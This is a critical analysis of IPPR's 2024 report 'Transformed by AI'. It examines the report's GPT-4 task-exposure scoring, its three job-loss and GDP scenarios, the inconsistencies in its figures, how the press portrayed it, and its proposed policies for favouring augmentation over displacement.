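# The worst, central and best cases in IPPR's 2024 report on generative AI and UK jobs

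## The report and how it scored which work AI could speed up

*Transformed by AI*, by Carsten Jung and Bhargav Srinivasa Desikan, is a report on how generative AI, meaning software that can read and create text, code and data, could affect work in the United Kingdom. The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British centre-left think tank, published it on 27 March 2024. The authors wanted to know how much of the country's work the technology could speed up, what that might do to jobs and output, and how far government could steer the result. Their scenarios range from 7.9 million jobs lost with no gain in GDP to no jobs lost and GDP about 13 per cent higher. All the scenarios start from one exercise, in which the authors asked GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, whether a person could do each of some 22,000 work tasks faster with its help.

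Jung was a senior economist at IPPR in 2024 and its head of AI when he wrote *The new politics of AI* (2025). By April 2026, when he and Roa Powell published *Acceleration is not a strategy* (2026), he was its interim associate director for economic policy and AI. Srinivasa Desikan has left IPPR. He is AI and tech lead at the Autonomy Institute, another think tank, and began a doctorate at Oxford in September 2025, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's profile page, *Bhargav Srinivasa Desikan*.

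### Terms and phases

The central term is exposure. A task is exposed if a person could do it at least 50 per cent faster with generative AI, and a job's exposure is the share of its tasks that are exposed. This includes tasks that still need a person, and Jung and Srinivasa Desikan note that exposure would be "significantly lower" if they counted only tasks that AI could do alone. IPPR dropped this distinction in its press release, *Up to 8 million UK jobs at risk from AI* (2024), which refers to "AI doing 59 per cent of tasks".

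An exposure score doesn't predict how an employer will use the saved time. The employer could get more or better output from the same workers (augmentation) or the same output from fewer workers (displacement). For example, an agency whose copywriters work faster can sell more copy or employ fewer copywriters.

The authors scored every task for two kinds of AI. "Here and now" AI is generative AI of early 2024, such as GPT-4, used without much change to how work is organised. Integrated AI is the same kind of model connected to company data and software and able to act, for instance by placing orders or making bookings. Their example is the payments firm Klarna, which announced in February 2024 that a GPT-4 system was completing two thirds of its customer queries.

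They also sketch how adoption might proceed. In phase 0, where they placed the economy from 2023, individuals experiment and large technology companies build platforms. In phase 1 organisations pick the easy cases, such as extracting information from a database that already exists. Phase 2 brings integrated AI. A system could order a restaurant kitchen's supplies, say, provided that the staff log the stock in an app. Phase 3 would rebuild whole processes around AI and would need new norms or regulations, because it includes things like advising patients on treatment or making personnel decisions. The authors attach no dates to the phases and stress that none of them will happen by itself. Their scores leave phase 3 out. (One sentence in the report has the assessment covering phases 2 and 3, but its gloss, exposure without significant change in norms, fits phases 1 and 2.)

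### From 22,000 tasks to a score

Jung and Srinivasa Desikan adapted their method from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). That paper estimated how much American work large language models could speed up, using the task lists in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan took tasks from the same database and linked them to British jobs through a crosswalk, a table that matches American occupations to those in the UK's Labour Force Survey.

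They then gave GPT-4 each task and the name of the occupation, and asked whether a human using GPT-4 or a similar model could do the task at least 50 per cent faster. GPT-4 could answer only yes or no. A passage sent with the question explained that such models can generate text, analyse data and use plug-ins.

For integrated AI, the authors wrote a longer passage describing a GPT-4-level system that had access to the internet, other software and specialist data, and could analyse images and video. They told GPT-4 to answer no if a task involved exercising authority, usually required a lot of empathy, carried high stakes, or would first need significant reorganisation, such as installing cameras or starting to record information. The authors used these rules to keep phase 3 out of the count. The rules concern society more than technology, so the integrated score mixes an estimate of what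 AI could speed up with a guess about where people would let it.

The share of yes answers gave each occupation its exposure, and weighting by hours worked gave the figure for the whole economy.

A table in the appendix explains how the authors scored individual tasks. Human resources and industrial relations officers, for example, monitor whether a company and its workforce are keeping to labour agreements. A simple chatbot could not speed this up much, so the task scores no for "here and now" AI. It scores yes for integrated AI, because a system could read the agreements, take in employees' reports of breaches through an app and check one against the other. Secondary school teachers' reports on pupils get the same two scores, because the model needs the school's records. The authors judged that both kinds of AI could speed up marketing directors' analysis of sales trends and that neither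 could speed up moderating a university class discussion, although they concede that one could imagine this in a virtual classroom.

The human resources example also shows how much room the rules leave for interpretation. An app through which employees report breaches looks like a new way of recording information, which GPT-4 was told to treat as a no. The example of restaurant staff logging their stock raises the same difficulty. A stricter reading of "significant" reorganisation would have lowered the integrated score, and the method doesn't specify how strict to be.

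### Which work and which workers

By this count, "here and now" AI exposes 11 per cent of tasks in the UK and integrated AI 59 per cent, both weighted by hours. The authors sorted the tasks into five types:

| Type of task | Exposed to "here and now" AI | Exposed to integrated AI |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive cognitive and analytical | 19% | 70% |
| Organisational and strategic | 13% | 78% |
| Non-repetitive cognitive and analytical | 8% | 72% |
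| Interpersonal and communication | 5% | 40% |
| Manual, operational and technical | 0% | 10% |

Automation since the 1970s mostly affected routine work, and that pattern roughly holds under "here and now" AI. But once the model has access to data and tools, non-routine analysis becomes as exposed as routine analysis (third row).

The rates for each task type do not quite match the headline figure of 59 per cent for integrated AI. Interpersonal tasks take up 32 per cent of working hours, and the report puts manual and social tasks together at about half. Even if all the remaining hours had the highest rate in the table, 78 per cent, the average would be about 54 per cent. Perhaps the rates for each type count every task equally, while the headline weights tasks by hours. The gap is too small to change the overall finding, but it is a reason to read 59 per cent as "somewhat over half".

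Personal assistants and other secretaries are the most exposed to "here and now" AI, at 69 per cent, followed by human resources administrators at 68 per cent. Marketing associates, a group of researchers, and authors, writers and translators are all at 65 per cent. The authors find that women are significantly more affected at this stage because they hold more of the secretarial and administrative jobs. The most exposed jobs pay medium or low wages. Integrated AI also exposes barristers, educational professionals and financial managers, and spreads exposure much more evenly across the pay scale. Two thirds of all jobs then count as highly exposed.

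IPPR also reports that entry-level staff face more risk than experienced colleagues, by 14 percentage points in administrative work and 16 across all jobs. But it measured experience with O\*NET's "job zones", which group occupations by the education, experience and training they require. The figures therefore compare occupations that need little preparation with those that need more, and don't show whether juniors face more risk than seniors in the same office.

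### Comparison with the American original

Eloundou and colleagues used finer categories. They labelled a task E1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it took at equal quality, and E2 if this would require additional software built on the model. They used the shares of tasks with each label to calculate three measures: a lower bound of E1 alone, a middle measure of E1 + 0.5 × E2, and an upper bound of E1 + E2. The lower bound came to about 15 per cent of American tasks, and the upper bound to between 47 and 56 per cent, depending on whether humans or GPT-4 did the labelling.

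The British 11 and 59 per cent correspond roughly to the two bounds. Counting tasks that only integrated AI exposes at half weight would give 11 + 24 = 35 per cent, compared with 31 to 35 per cent in the American data. This similarity is weak corroboration, however, because both teams drew on the same task database, asked similar questions and used GPT-4 as a rater.

Researchers disagree about how much weight integration deserves. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, had seven newer models rate 18,796 pairs of tasks and occupations and combined the ratings with data on actual use of the model Claude. Compared with what the 2023 scores imply, they counted fewer exposed workers when they gave integration half weight and more when they gave it none. They conclude that no data can settle the right weight, and that anyone who publishes such an index should show the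 alternatives. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan did well on this point by keeping their two figures separate.

The two studies differ on pay. Eloundou and colleagues found that exposure rises with wages. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan attribute the difference to the phase of deployment, since their own integrated scores look more like the American ones. That can explain only part of the difference, because in the American data even the lower bound, which leaves out all additional software, rises from job zone 1 to job zone 4, and median pay rises with each zone. On the middle measure, no workers in zone 1 are in occupations with more than half their tasks exposed, compared with 34.5 per cent in zone 4. The wording of the question or the mix of British jobs may account for the rest.

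A British study, *Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2025), points the same way. It combined AI ratings with surveys in which workers described their own jobs. It found no gap in exposure between women and men, and workers in their twenties were about seven percentile points less exposed than those aged 30 to 59. Its index gives integration half weight, so it blends the two stages. The concentration on secretaries, and hence on women, may well be real for the first stage and fade in the second, but the claim about entry-level workers has less support.

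### How far to trust the scores

Jung and Srinivasa Desikan scored a sample of tasks themselves and compared their answers with GPT-4's. They agreed on 87 per cent of tasks for "here and now" AI and 76 per cent for integrated AI. The higher figure is less impressive because GPT-4 answered "yes" for only about one task in nine, so answering "no" for every task would have matched it about 89 per cent of the time. Similarly, in the American study, humans and GPT-4 agreed on 80.8 per cent of labels for direct exposure, but the correlation between them was only 0.22 because they often disagreed about which minority of tasks was exposed.

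For integrated AI, the split between yes and no is closer to even, and 76 per cent is real but moderate agreement. The appendix also reports a correlation of 0.8 on a sample of 250 tasks. This must come from another sample or another way of scoring, because two sets of yes-or-no labels that match 76 per cent of the time can have a correlation of about 0.6 at most. The check was also not independent, because the authors had tuned GPT-4's judgements using the principles behind their own. They did not ask people who do the jobs, which Eloundou and colleagues say is necessary for good labels but did not do themselves.

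A larger worry is that the model rated its own usefulness. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) had three newer models score identical tasks with the American rubric in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* Average exposure differed 3.6-fold between models, and agreement fell as low as 57 per cent. Northwestern University's account of the work, *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, gives the range as 14 to 51 per cent of the average job's tasks. Claude 4.5 ranked accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini 2.5 ranked them much lower. The researchers call the approach circular and recommend that any such study report results from several models, whereas Jung and Srinivasa Desikan reported results from one.

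Other tests give more support to the ranking of jobs, though not to the percentages. Henseke and colleagues ran nine models on the same British tasks and found rank correlations between 0.74 and 0.92 for each pair of models, whereas Yin's team found rankings that barely correlated. The form of the question probably explains much of the difference. Henseke and colleagues asked for probabilities across four levels of exposure. When they tried the original American rubric, which allows only a single category, agreement with the same model's probability ratings was only 0.57. A yes-or-no answer is cruder still, because a task that AI speeds up by 45 per cent counts for nothing, while one that just passes 50 per cent counts in full.

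A better rubric can make different models' scores more alike. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) examines a different question, which tasks AI could master through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The three current models it used gave a score of zero to almost the same share of tasks, between 42.8 and 43.9 per cent. Such agreement doesn't prove that the scores are accurate, because the models were trained on much of the same commentary on AI and jobs, and Henseke and colleagues point out that averaging cannot remove an error that all the models share.

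Workers' own judgements are the more demanding test. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared 33 set-ups of AI judges with 4,501 ratings by people with experience in the relevant occupations, taken from a survey of 45,796 such ratings. These people rated finished AI answers to workplace tasks, which is related to, but different from, scoring which work AI could speed up. The AI judges did better than chance at picking the answer that workers preferred. Workers rated 61.1 per cent of the answers good enough to use, while the judges' figures ranged from 3.0 to 97.9 per cent.

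The task descriptions are American and break each job into separate items. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, observe that every mapping to another country's occupations adds assumptions about which jobs are equivalent, and that lists of tasks omit tacit knowledge, relationships and the way one piece of work leads to the next. They also note that scores tied to GPT-4 describe a model that newer ones far surpass. The British surveys avoid the American descriptions, and they confirm the broadest part of IPPR's findings. All nine of Henseke's models rank physical strength and stamina at the bottom of 44 work activities, and reading and writing long documents near the top.

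The percentages are much less reliable than the ranking. When Henseke and colleagues raised the required time saving from a quarter to a half, the share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 on their index fell from 29 to 4 per cent, while the ranking hardly changed. When the required saving stayed at a quarter, that share ranged from under 0.1 to 38 per cent depending on the model. IPPR's central case depends on this kind of count, because it treats a job as displaced or augmented according to whether its exposure is above 40 per cent.

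## How the three scenarios turn exposure into jobs lost and output gained

To turn exposure into jobs and output, Jung and Srinivasa Desikan had to assume what employers would do with the time saved. They worked out three cases for each kind of AI. In the worst case, employers use every gain to employ fewer workers. In the best case, they keep every worker and sell all the extra output. The central case mixes the two.

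| Case | "Here and now" AI: jobs lost | "Here and now" AI: output gained | Integrated AI: jobs lost | Integrated AI: output gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst (full displacement) | 1.5 million | None | 7.9 million | None |
| Central | 545,000 | £64bn (3.1% of GDP) | 4.4 million | £144bn (6.3% of GDP) |
| Best (full augmentation) | None | £92bn (4% of GDP) | None | £305bn (13.4% of GDP) |

The gains are per year, and the authors give no date by which any of this would happen.

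### The assumptions

All six cases assume that employers use AI wherever it can be used, although IPPR expects large firms to adopt it faster than small ones. They also assume that AI makes each exposed task exactly 50 per cent faster, the smallest speed-up that counts as exposure, and leaves all other tasks unchanged. IPPR uses a job's wage as a proxy for its value and assigns each task a share of that value, so speeding up a barrister's work adds more to GDP than speeding up the same share of a receptionist's.

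The three cases assume different levels of demand, and therefore different needs for workers. In the worst case, customers buy the same amount as before, so employers need fewer people, and those who lose their jobs find no other work. In the best case, customers buy all the extra output that workers produce, whether more goods and services or better ones. The central case applies the worst-case assumption to jobs with more than 40 per cent exposure and the best-case assumption to jobs with less.

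The lack of growth in the worst case is therefore an assumption, not a finding. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan write that this case shows widespread AI "need not go hand in hand with improved aggregate performance". It shows that this combination is arithmetically possible, but not that it is likely. GDP could also fall. Their introduction cites economic modelling in which heavy job losses reduce consumer spending and lower GDP. The worst case omits this effect, so 7.9 million people lose their wages but total spending doesn't change.

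The calculation also includes no tax, subsidy, regulation or training scheme. The authors conclude that the outcome "hugely depends on policy choices", but they varied only demand and employers' behaviour. They argue separately that policy can influence both, and it may well do so, but the scenarios don't test this.

### A worked example

Take an invented job with 100 workers and 60 per cent exposure, and suppose that exposed tasks take up 60 of every 100 hours. The result depends on how one reads "50 per cent faster". By the definition that Eloundou and colleagues used, an exposed task takes half the time or less. In everyday speech, though, a car that goes 50 per cent faster covers one and a half times the distance in an hour, and on that reading a task still takes two thirds of the time. (The arithmetic here and in the rest of the section is not IPPR's.)

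| | Exposed tasks take half the time | Exposed tasks take two thirds of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Hours needed for what used to take 100 | 40 + 30 = 70 | 40 + 40 = 80 |
| Displacement: jobs lost at the same output | 30 | 20 |
| Augmentation: extra output from all 100 workers | 43% | 25% |

The last row assumes that workers spread the time they save over the whole job.

Jung and Srinivasa Desikan don't say which reading they used, but their results fit the first one better. They describe 6 per cent of jobs as automatable with "here and now" AI. ONS, the national statistics office, put UK employment at 32.98 million for December 2023 to February 2024, so 6 per cent is about 2 million jobs. If these are the jobs above the 40 per cent line, the central case removes 545,000 of them, or between 25 and 30 per cent. A loss of that size requires average exposure of about 55 per cent if exposed tasks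 take half the time, which is plausible for this group. If they take two thirds of the time, it requires about 83 per cent, but the most exposed occupation scores only 69.

In this example, AI saves three hours in every ten without taking over anyone's whole job, and the employer responds by cutting 30 posts out of 100. The 7.9 million jobs lost in the worst case are the sum of such partial savings across the workforce. IPPR's press release described that case as one in which "all jobs at risk are replaced by AI", which sounds as if AI could do 7.9 million particular jobs from start to finish.

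### The 40 per cent line

The central case takes its job losses from the worst case, for jobs above the line, and its output gain from the best case, for jobs below it. Setting the line at zero would apply the displacement rule to every exposed job and produce the worst case, while setting it at 100 per cent would produce the best case. The three cases therefore differ only in where the line is set, and the central case depends on the reasons for setting it at 40 per cent.

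They give no reason for this figure, which also appears in one of their charts to mark the types of task that count as highly exposed. It is harmless there, but in the central case they use it to decide whether customers want more of what a job produces, which exposure doesn't measure. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan suggest that there may be a limit to how much copywriting anyone needs. If so, the limit depends on the market for copy and would be the same whether AI could speed up 35 or 65 per cent of a copywriter's tasks. Two equally exposed jobs can therefore fare quite differently if demand for what they produce differs.

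A sharp line also means that jobs with almost the same exposure can have very different outcomes. Suppose again that exposed tasks take half the time. In a job with 39 per cent exposure, all 100 workers stay and produce about 24 per cent more. In a job with 41 per cent exposure, about 20 of the 100 lose their jobs and output doesn't rise. GPT-4 and the authors disagreed on about a quarter of the tasks they both scored for integrated AI, so many jobs near the line may fall on one side or the other by chance.

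Lowering the line would increase the job losses in the central case and shrink its output gain, and raising it would do the opposite. The report gives no results for other lines, so it doesn't show how sensitive the totals are to this choice. They could change substantially, since for integrated AI the central case has 3.5 million fewer job losses than the worst case and £161bn less output than the best.

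The central figure for integrated AI also looks too low by IPPR's own rule. IPPR reports that two thirds of jobs are highly exposed to integrated AI, and in the chart it defines high exposure as more than 40 per cent. Those jobs should account for more than two thirds of the worst-case losses, because AI saves more time in them than in the rest. That would be over 5.3 million jobs, whereas the central case has 4.4 million. The central case therefore understates the losses unless "highly exposed" means something different for jobs than for types of task, which it may.

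### Who receives the gains

In the worked example, displacement leaves 70 people producing what 100 used to. If the employer kept the total wage bill the same, each of them would earn 43 per cent more. If the employer kept the savings, pay would stay the same and profits would rise. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan therefore say that displacement could benefit the workers who keep their jobs or the owners of the company, and that wage gains might exceed 30 per cent in some cases but might equally be nil.

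The upper figure comes from the report's productivity estimates in the central case for "here and now" AI. Output per worker rises by 35 per cent in secretarial occupations, 32 per cent in customer service and 27 per cent in administration. Pay would rise by the same percentages only if workers captured the whole gain, and the model includes no mechanism for that. The report cites a proposal from the Trades Union Congress, the federation of British unions, to require employers to consult staff when introducing AI, which would give staff a chance to negotiate over pay.

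These averages include the effect of job losses. In an occupation above the line, output per worker rises because fewer people produce the same amount, so only the secretaries who kept their jobs would get a 35 per cent pay rise.

The averages are also hard to reconcile with the report's claim that about a third of administrative jobs could be displaced in the same case. If a third of the workers went and output held steady, each remaining worker would have to produce 50 per cent more. A 27 per cent rise in output per worker would allow at most about 21 per cent of the jobs to go. The chart behind the claim counts jobs "exposed to" displacement, so the third probably refers to people working in occupations above the line, most of whom would keep their jobs.

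The scenarios don't consider that customers could also benefit, since competition could turn some of the savings into lower prices. The report mentions this elsewhere as one reason why earlier waves of automation created new work. It also doesn't mention deducting the cost of the AI itself.

### Do the figures add up?

Some of the report's figures are slightly inconsistent, though not enough to change the overall picture, and they seem to come from more than one version of the results. Dividing each gain by its stated share of GDP should always give the same GDP. It gives about £2.3 trillion for the central and best integrated cases and the best "here and now" case, but less than £2.1 trillion for the central "here and now" case, where the gain is £64bn or 3.1 per cent. If GDP were £2.3 trillion, £64bn would be 2.8 per cent. The central gain from integrated AI is 6.3 per cent in the table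 and 6.4 per cent in the summary. The best-case gain is 13.4 per cent in the table but "as much as 12 per cent" in the final chapter, and £305bn in the table but £306bn in the press release.

The gap between the worst and best cases is larger. Subtracting the worst case's 7.9 million lost jobs from the ONS total of 33 million leaves 25.1 million workers. If they produce as much as all 33 million did, output per worker rises by 31.5 per cent. In the best case, AI speeds up the same tasks by the same amount and everyone keeps their job, yet output rises by only 13.4 per cent.

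The choice of employment total hardly changes the implied rise in output per worker. The rise is still just under 30 per cent with the House of Commons Library's total of 34.62 million for July to September 2026, though the Library warns that the underlying survey is less reliable than usual.

Valuing gains by wages probably explains most of the gap. The 7.9 million are 24 per cent of the workforce, but wages are only part of GDP, which also includes profits and rents. If wages made up 56 per cent of GDP, the time of 24 per cent of workers would be worth about 13.4 per cent of it. This method is defensible because extra labour adds less to output when the buildings and equipment stay the same. But the two headline numbers are measured differently, and readers who compare 7.9 million jobs with 13 per cent of GDP are likely to think that the same productivity gain could produce either result.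 If output per worker rose by 13.4 per cent and total output stayed constant, about 3.9 million jobs would go, half the published number.

The same explanation doesn't work for "here and now" AI. For it to work, wages would have to make up nearly 90 per cent of the economy, because the worst case removes 4.5 per cent of jobs and the best case adds 4 per cent to GDP. Dividing each best-case gain by the matching worst-case job losses gives about £39,000 per job for integrated AI and £61,000 for "here and now" AI. One would expect the second figure to be lower, because IPPR found that "here and now" AI mainly affects medium- and low-paid work. At least one of the "here and now" figures is probably wrong, or depends on a step that IPPR didn't describe.

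### From illustration to warning

Jung and Srinivasa Desikan write that the scenarios are "not predictions" but tools for thinking through what could plausibly happen, and they call the worst one "extreme, merely for illustrative purposes". They also say they don't expect an immediate "job apocalypse".

IPPR's press release kept some of this caution. It called the scenarios illustrative, set out all six cases and said that a jobs apocalypse was not inevitable. But it said that if the government didn't act and companies were left to decide for themselves, the worst case was "a real possibility". The modelling doesn't support that claim. For the worst case to happen, every employer would have to take the whole gain in job cuts, customers would have to buy nothing extra, and none of the 7.9 million could find other work. IPPR gave no probability for any of these conditions and did not model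 how government inaction would affect them.

Some coverage went further. Landi (2024), in *Up to eight million UK jobs at risk from AI, report says*, told Independent readers that the figure came from a "worst case scenario". Anghel (2024), in *AI ‘apocalypse’ could wipe out 8 million jobs in the U.K*, a Bloomberg story that Fortune also ran, wrote that researchers estimated AI "will wipe out 8 million jobs" if policy didn't change. That turns an illustration into a conditional forecast, although the press release had already made government action the condition. The trade site AI News (2024) reported a warning of an "imminent 'job apocalypse'", the opposite of what IPPR had written.

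The central case changed in a similar way. City AM's *AI could add £144bn to GDP over next five years* called it "more likely, according to IPPR". Neither the report nor the press release ranks the cases by likelihood, though readers might infer a ranking from the word "central". The five-year period probably comes from Jung's remark in the press release that AI could transform knowledge work over that time, and not from the scenarios. City AM also wrote that 59 per cent of *jobs* were at risk, but IPPR's figure was for tasks.

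In IPPR's *Government’s AI Action Plan is a first step* (2025), Jung said that its research had "found" that AI could lead either to eight million job losses and no GDP gains or to no job losses and gains of up to £306bn. He left out the caveats and the central case, leaving only the two extremes, which the 2024 report had introduced to illustrate how the model works.

The government at the time dismissed the research as "hugely speculative". A spokesperson for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology told the press that numerous other reports predicted "a huge creation in jobs" and that the government had invested £290 million in skills and talent since 2018. The statement, which Landi quotes at length, did not name those reports or identify any error in IPPR's.

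"Speculative" is a fair description of the scenarios, and Jung and Srinivasa Desikan had more or less said so themselves. Their caveats answer that criticism of the extreme cases, which were illustrations rather than forecasts. The caveats don't cover the unexplained 40 per cent line or the claim that government inaction makes the worst case a real possibility. The department's point about new jobs also has some force. The report discusses the creation of new work at length, but the best possible result for employment in its table is no change, so none of the published scenarios shows AI leaving more people in work than before.

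## The policies meant to favour augmentation over replacement

The scenarios don't cover what happens to people after they lose their jobs. In earlier waves of automation, many people who lost their jobs, or their children, found new kinds of work. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan cite research by the economist David Autor and colleagues that about 60 per cent of today's American jobs did not exist in 1940. They give three reasons not to count on this happening again. First, earlier changes took decades, so children did different work from their parents and few adults had to switch. Second, some changes did lasting harm. When textile production moved from homes to factories, women lost so much work that their share of employment did not return to its late 18th-century peak until the 1980s. Third, people whose skills don't fit the vacancies find it hard to move quickly.

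### The shortage of similar jobs

IPPR estimated where displaced workers might go by matching the jobs that AI displaces in the central case with jobs that AI doesn't displace. For each pair of jobs, it compared the descriptions of the tasks that AI could not automate, using neural embeddings, which turn text into numbers so that a computer can measure how close two passages are in meaning. It also compared seniority, so that the method would suggest only moves at roughly the same career level.

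Most of the matches are from one office job to another. In the analysis, about 140,000 people move from miscellaneous administrative work into managing transport and distribution, and 120,000 from customer service into shop work. Some elementary administrative jobs would gain workers equal to more than 75 per cent of their present workforce, and some hospitality jobs about 50 per cent.

Jung and Srinivasa Desikan assumed that demand for the receiving jobs would not grow. In an occupation with a 75 per cent inflow, 175 people would then compete for every 100 posts. Retraining could make all 175 good candidates, but it would not create the 75 extra posts they need. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan expect wages in these occupations to fall unless people share the work by each working fewer hours. They therefore want policies that create jobs as well as policies that prepare people for them.

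The matches are rough. The receiving occupations include barristers, judges and owners of bed and breakfasts, although an office worker would need years of legal training to become a barrister or judge, and a property to run a bed and breakfast. Similar task descriptions don't show that a move is feasible, so the real choice of jobs is probably narrower. IPPR also doesn't specify which kind of AI this analysis assumes. It lists barristers elsewhere among the jobs exposed to integrated AI, which suggests that the analysis used "here and now" AI. With integrated AI, more people would need new work and fewer occupations could take them.

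### Three aims and nine instruments

Jung and Srinivasa Desikan call their answer a "job-centric industrial strategy". It has three aims, each with three instruments, and they guess how soon each instrument would have an effect:

| Aim | Instrument | Time to take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Protect jobs and workers' gains | Incentives to augment jobs | Medium term |
| | Ringfencing tasks for people | Medium term |
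| | Changing tax incentives | Short term |
| Create jobs and support moves | Incentives for jobs with low exposure | Medium term |
| | Retraining | Long term |
| | Competition policy that helps small firms adopt AI | Medium term |
| Cushion lower demand for labour | Shorter working hours | Short term |
| | Taxes on the gains from automation | Medium term |
| | Wider social security, possibly a universal basic income | Medium term |

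IPPR doesn't define these terms in years or give a tax rate, subsidy rate or cost for any policy. It suggests that a new central institution would probably have to coordinate the policies, but doesn't describe that institution's powers or its place in government. It leaves detailed guidance to future work.

### Tax incentives and augmentation subsidies

British employers pay National Insurance contributions on wages but not on software. If a worker and a program do a task equally well at the same cost before tax, the employer saves money by choosing the program. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan, citing the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, argue that the British and American tax systems encourage full automation in this way. They would end this tax advantage and consider "augmentation subsidies" for firms that use AI to make their workers more productive.

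Ending the tax advantage would take more than abolishing full expensing, which lets companies deduct the whole cost of qualifying equipment from their taxable profits in the year they buy it. Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, kept this relief in her November 2025 Budget speech (Labour Party, *The Labour Budget*, 2025). It mostly gives equipment the same treatment as wages, which companies can already deduct in the year they pay them. Many firms also rent AI by subscription, which they can deduct as a running cost with or without the relief. Much of the tax advantage therefore comes from National Insurance. Cutting National Insurance would favour employment without anyone having to classify software, but it would be expensive because every employer would benefit, including those that never planned to automate.

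A subsidy aimed only at augmentation would need a test to distinguish it from replacement, because the same software can be used for either. In their April 2026 report, Powell and Jung propose to reward firms "for raising worker productivity rather than automating roles". But productivity can't be the test, because in the previous section's worked example, output per worker rises by the same 43 per cent whether the employer keeps everyone or cuts 30 posts.

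An official could look at headcount instead, but that would reward firms that were going to grow anyway and penalise firms that shrank because they lost a customer. It could also miss jobs lost at other firms. Suppose an agency keeps its copywriters, doubles their output and takes the business of a rival, which then closes. The agency would qualify for the subsidy because it has augmented its workers, even though the industry now employs fewer people. Whether AI augments or displaces workers depends on total demand, which an official can't see in any single firm's accounts.

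Economists disagree about whether governments should use tax to steer technology. Powell and Jung draw on a 2026 paper by Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson that argues for "pro-worker" AI. The 2024 report counts Autor among the sceptics about large job losses, so the case for steering doesn't depend on expecting them. The classic argument against steering comes from Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, who showed in 1971 that a government with a full enough set of other taxes should not tax the inputs firms use, because that leaves less to share. It should let firms produce as cheaply as they can and redistribute afterwards. Real governments don't have such a set of taxes, and redistribution does not replace what people value in work besides pay, which Jung and Srinivasa Desikan consider important.

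Era Dabla-Norris and Ruud de Mooij of the International Monetary Fund, whom Powell and Jung also cite, take a middle position. They would strengthen taxes on capital income and reconsider tax breaks that favour automation, but they advise against a special tax on AI because it could slow investment and would be hard to implement. This seems the most defensible approach, because a government can remove a tax advantage without knowing what each firm does with its software, which it would need to know to pay an augmentation subsidy.

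### Ringfencing

Ringfencing means requiring or rewarding continued human involvement in chosen tasks, even where AI could do them. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan suggest five kinds of task: those that depend on personal trust, those that call for moral judgement, original creative work, high-stakes decisions, and complex problems in changing conditions. AI could still help. For example, a doctor might use it to analyse a scan but would make the diagnosis and tell the patient.

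The process is a cycle in which businesses, unions and policymakers, perhaps with citizens' juries, first agree why a task needs a person. Organisations then design their software and procedures around that decision, which may include withholding some data from AI companies. They publish the expected changes to jobs, and a public body could track these across the economy. Later reviews check whether the original reasons still hold and whether the new way of working has achieved its aims.

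The reviews matter because some reasons for ring-fencing tasks will stop applying as AI improves. IPPR justifies a human role in high-stakes decisions partly by the limits of "current AI capabilities", meaning those of early 2024. Other reasons don't depend on what AI can do. A patient may want to hear a diagnosis from a person however accurate the software is. IPPR also accepts "simply the desire to keep humans working" as a reason. The drawback is clearest in this case, because if software could do the task equally well, customers or taxpayers would pay more, or wait longer, to preserve someone's job. Unions and employers who already do the work would have an interest in ring-fencing many tasks.

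Ringfencing would also save fewer of the threatened jobs than one might expect. The scoring rules for integrated AI already excluded high-stakes and highly empathetic work, so much of what IPPR proposes to ringfence was not among the 59 per cent of tasks counted as exposed. The jobs lost in the central case come largely from office work, which IPPR would not ringfence and expects to shrink as a share of the economy. Ringfencing is better suited to phase 3, when organisations might start to use AI for the tasks that the scoring excluded.

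### Green jobs, social jobs and Baumol's cost disease

A more direct response to the shortage of jobs is to create work that AI cannot easily speed up. Green jobs involve more manual and technical tasks than others, so Jung and Srinivasa Desikan see a green industrial strategy as a first step. They cite an estimate from the Climate Change Committee, the government's statutory adviser, that such a strategy could create up to 725,000 jobs by 2030. That is more than the 545,000 jobs lost in the central case for "here and now" AI, but about a sixth of the 4.4 million lost in the case for integrated AI. They concede that the strategy would probably not be enough, and that many displaced office workers would lack the skills for manual and technical work.

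The report therefore adds a thought experiment about "social occupations", in which interpersonal tasks take up at least 40 per cent of working hours. Examples include social workers, mental health nurses, sports coaches and secondary school teachers. Government would recognise qualifications, build career paths and improve pay, while AI took over paperwork and left staff more time for people. Social care and mental health services need this because they ration the time staff spend with people and have many vacancies.

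Care already has more jobs than applicants because, according to the report, the work is undervalued and badly paid. Attracting former secretaries means paying more, and taxpayers would have to fund the increase because much of the sector relies on public money. The report does not estimate the cost.

Jung and Srinivasa Desikan expect Baumol's cost disease to help, by making ringfenced and less exposed tasks grow as a share of GDP and employ relatively more people. In the 1960s the economist William Baumol observed that a string quartet takes as many musicians to perform as it ever did, while factories need far fewer workers to make the same goods. Musicians' pay must still keep up with pay elsewhere, or they would leave, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. The same applies to teaching and care. As technology makes other things cheaper, people spend a growing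 share of their money on these services.

A sector's share of spending can rise without creating jobs. Suppose a household spends £50 a week on services produced in offices and £50 on care, and AI halves the price of the office services. If the household buys the same amount of each, care's share of its spending rises from a half to two thirds, but care employs no more people. Care gains jobs only if the household uses the £25 it has saved to buy more care. It can't do so if the office firms keep their prices up and take the saving as profit. Where the state pays for care, the money must first reach the Treasury as tax.

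Baumol's mechanism also fits poorly with the job-similarity analysis, which held demand for the receiving jobs constant. If spending on less exposed services grew, some of those jobs could absorb more people, and the shortage would be smaller than the 75 per cent inflows imply. IPPR attributes the growth partly to policy, but also notes that spending has shifted from agriculture and manufacturing towards services for a century without any ringfence against AI.

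### Retraining, hours and income

For retraining, IPPR proposes a National Employment Service, an idea from one of its earlier publications. The service would tell people which career changes are realistic and how to train for them. This would be most useful for moves into care or green work, because those jobs often differ from the ones people are losing. Training takes time, and IPPR expects retraining to be the slowest of its nine instruments. Retraining also depends on the other instruments to create vacancies.

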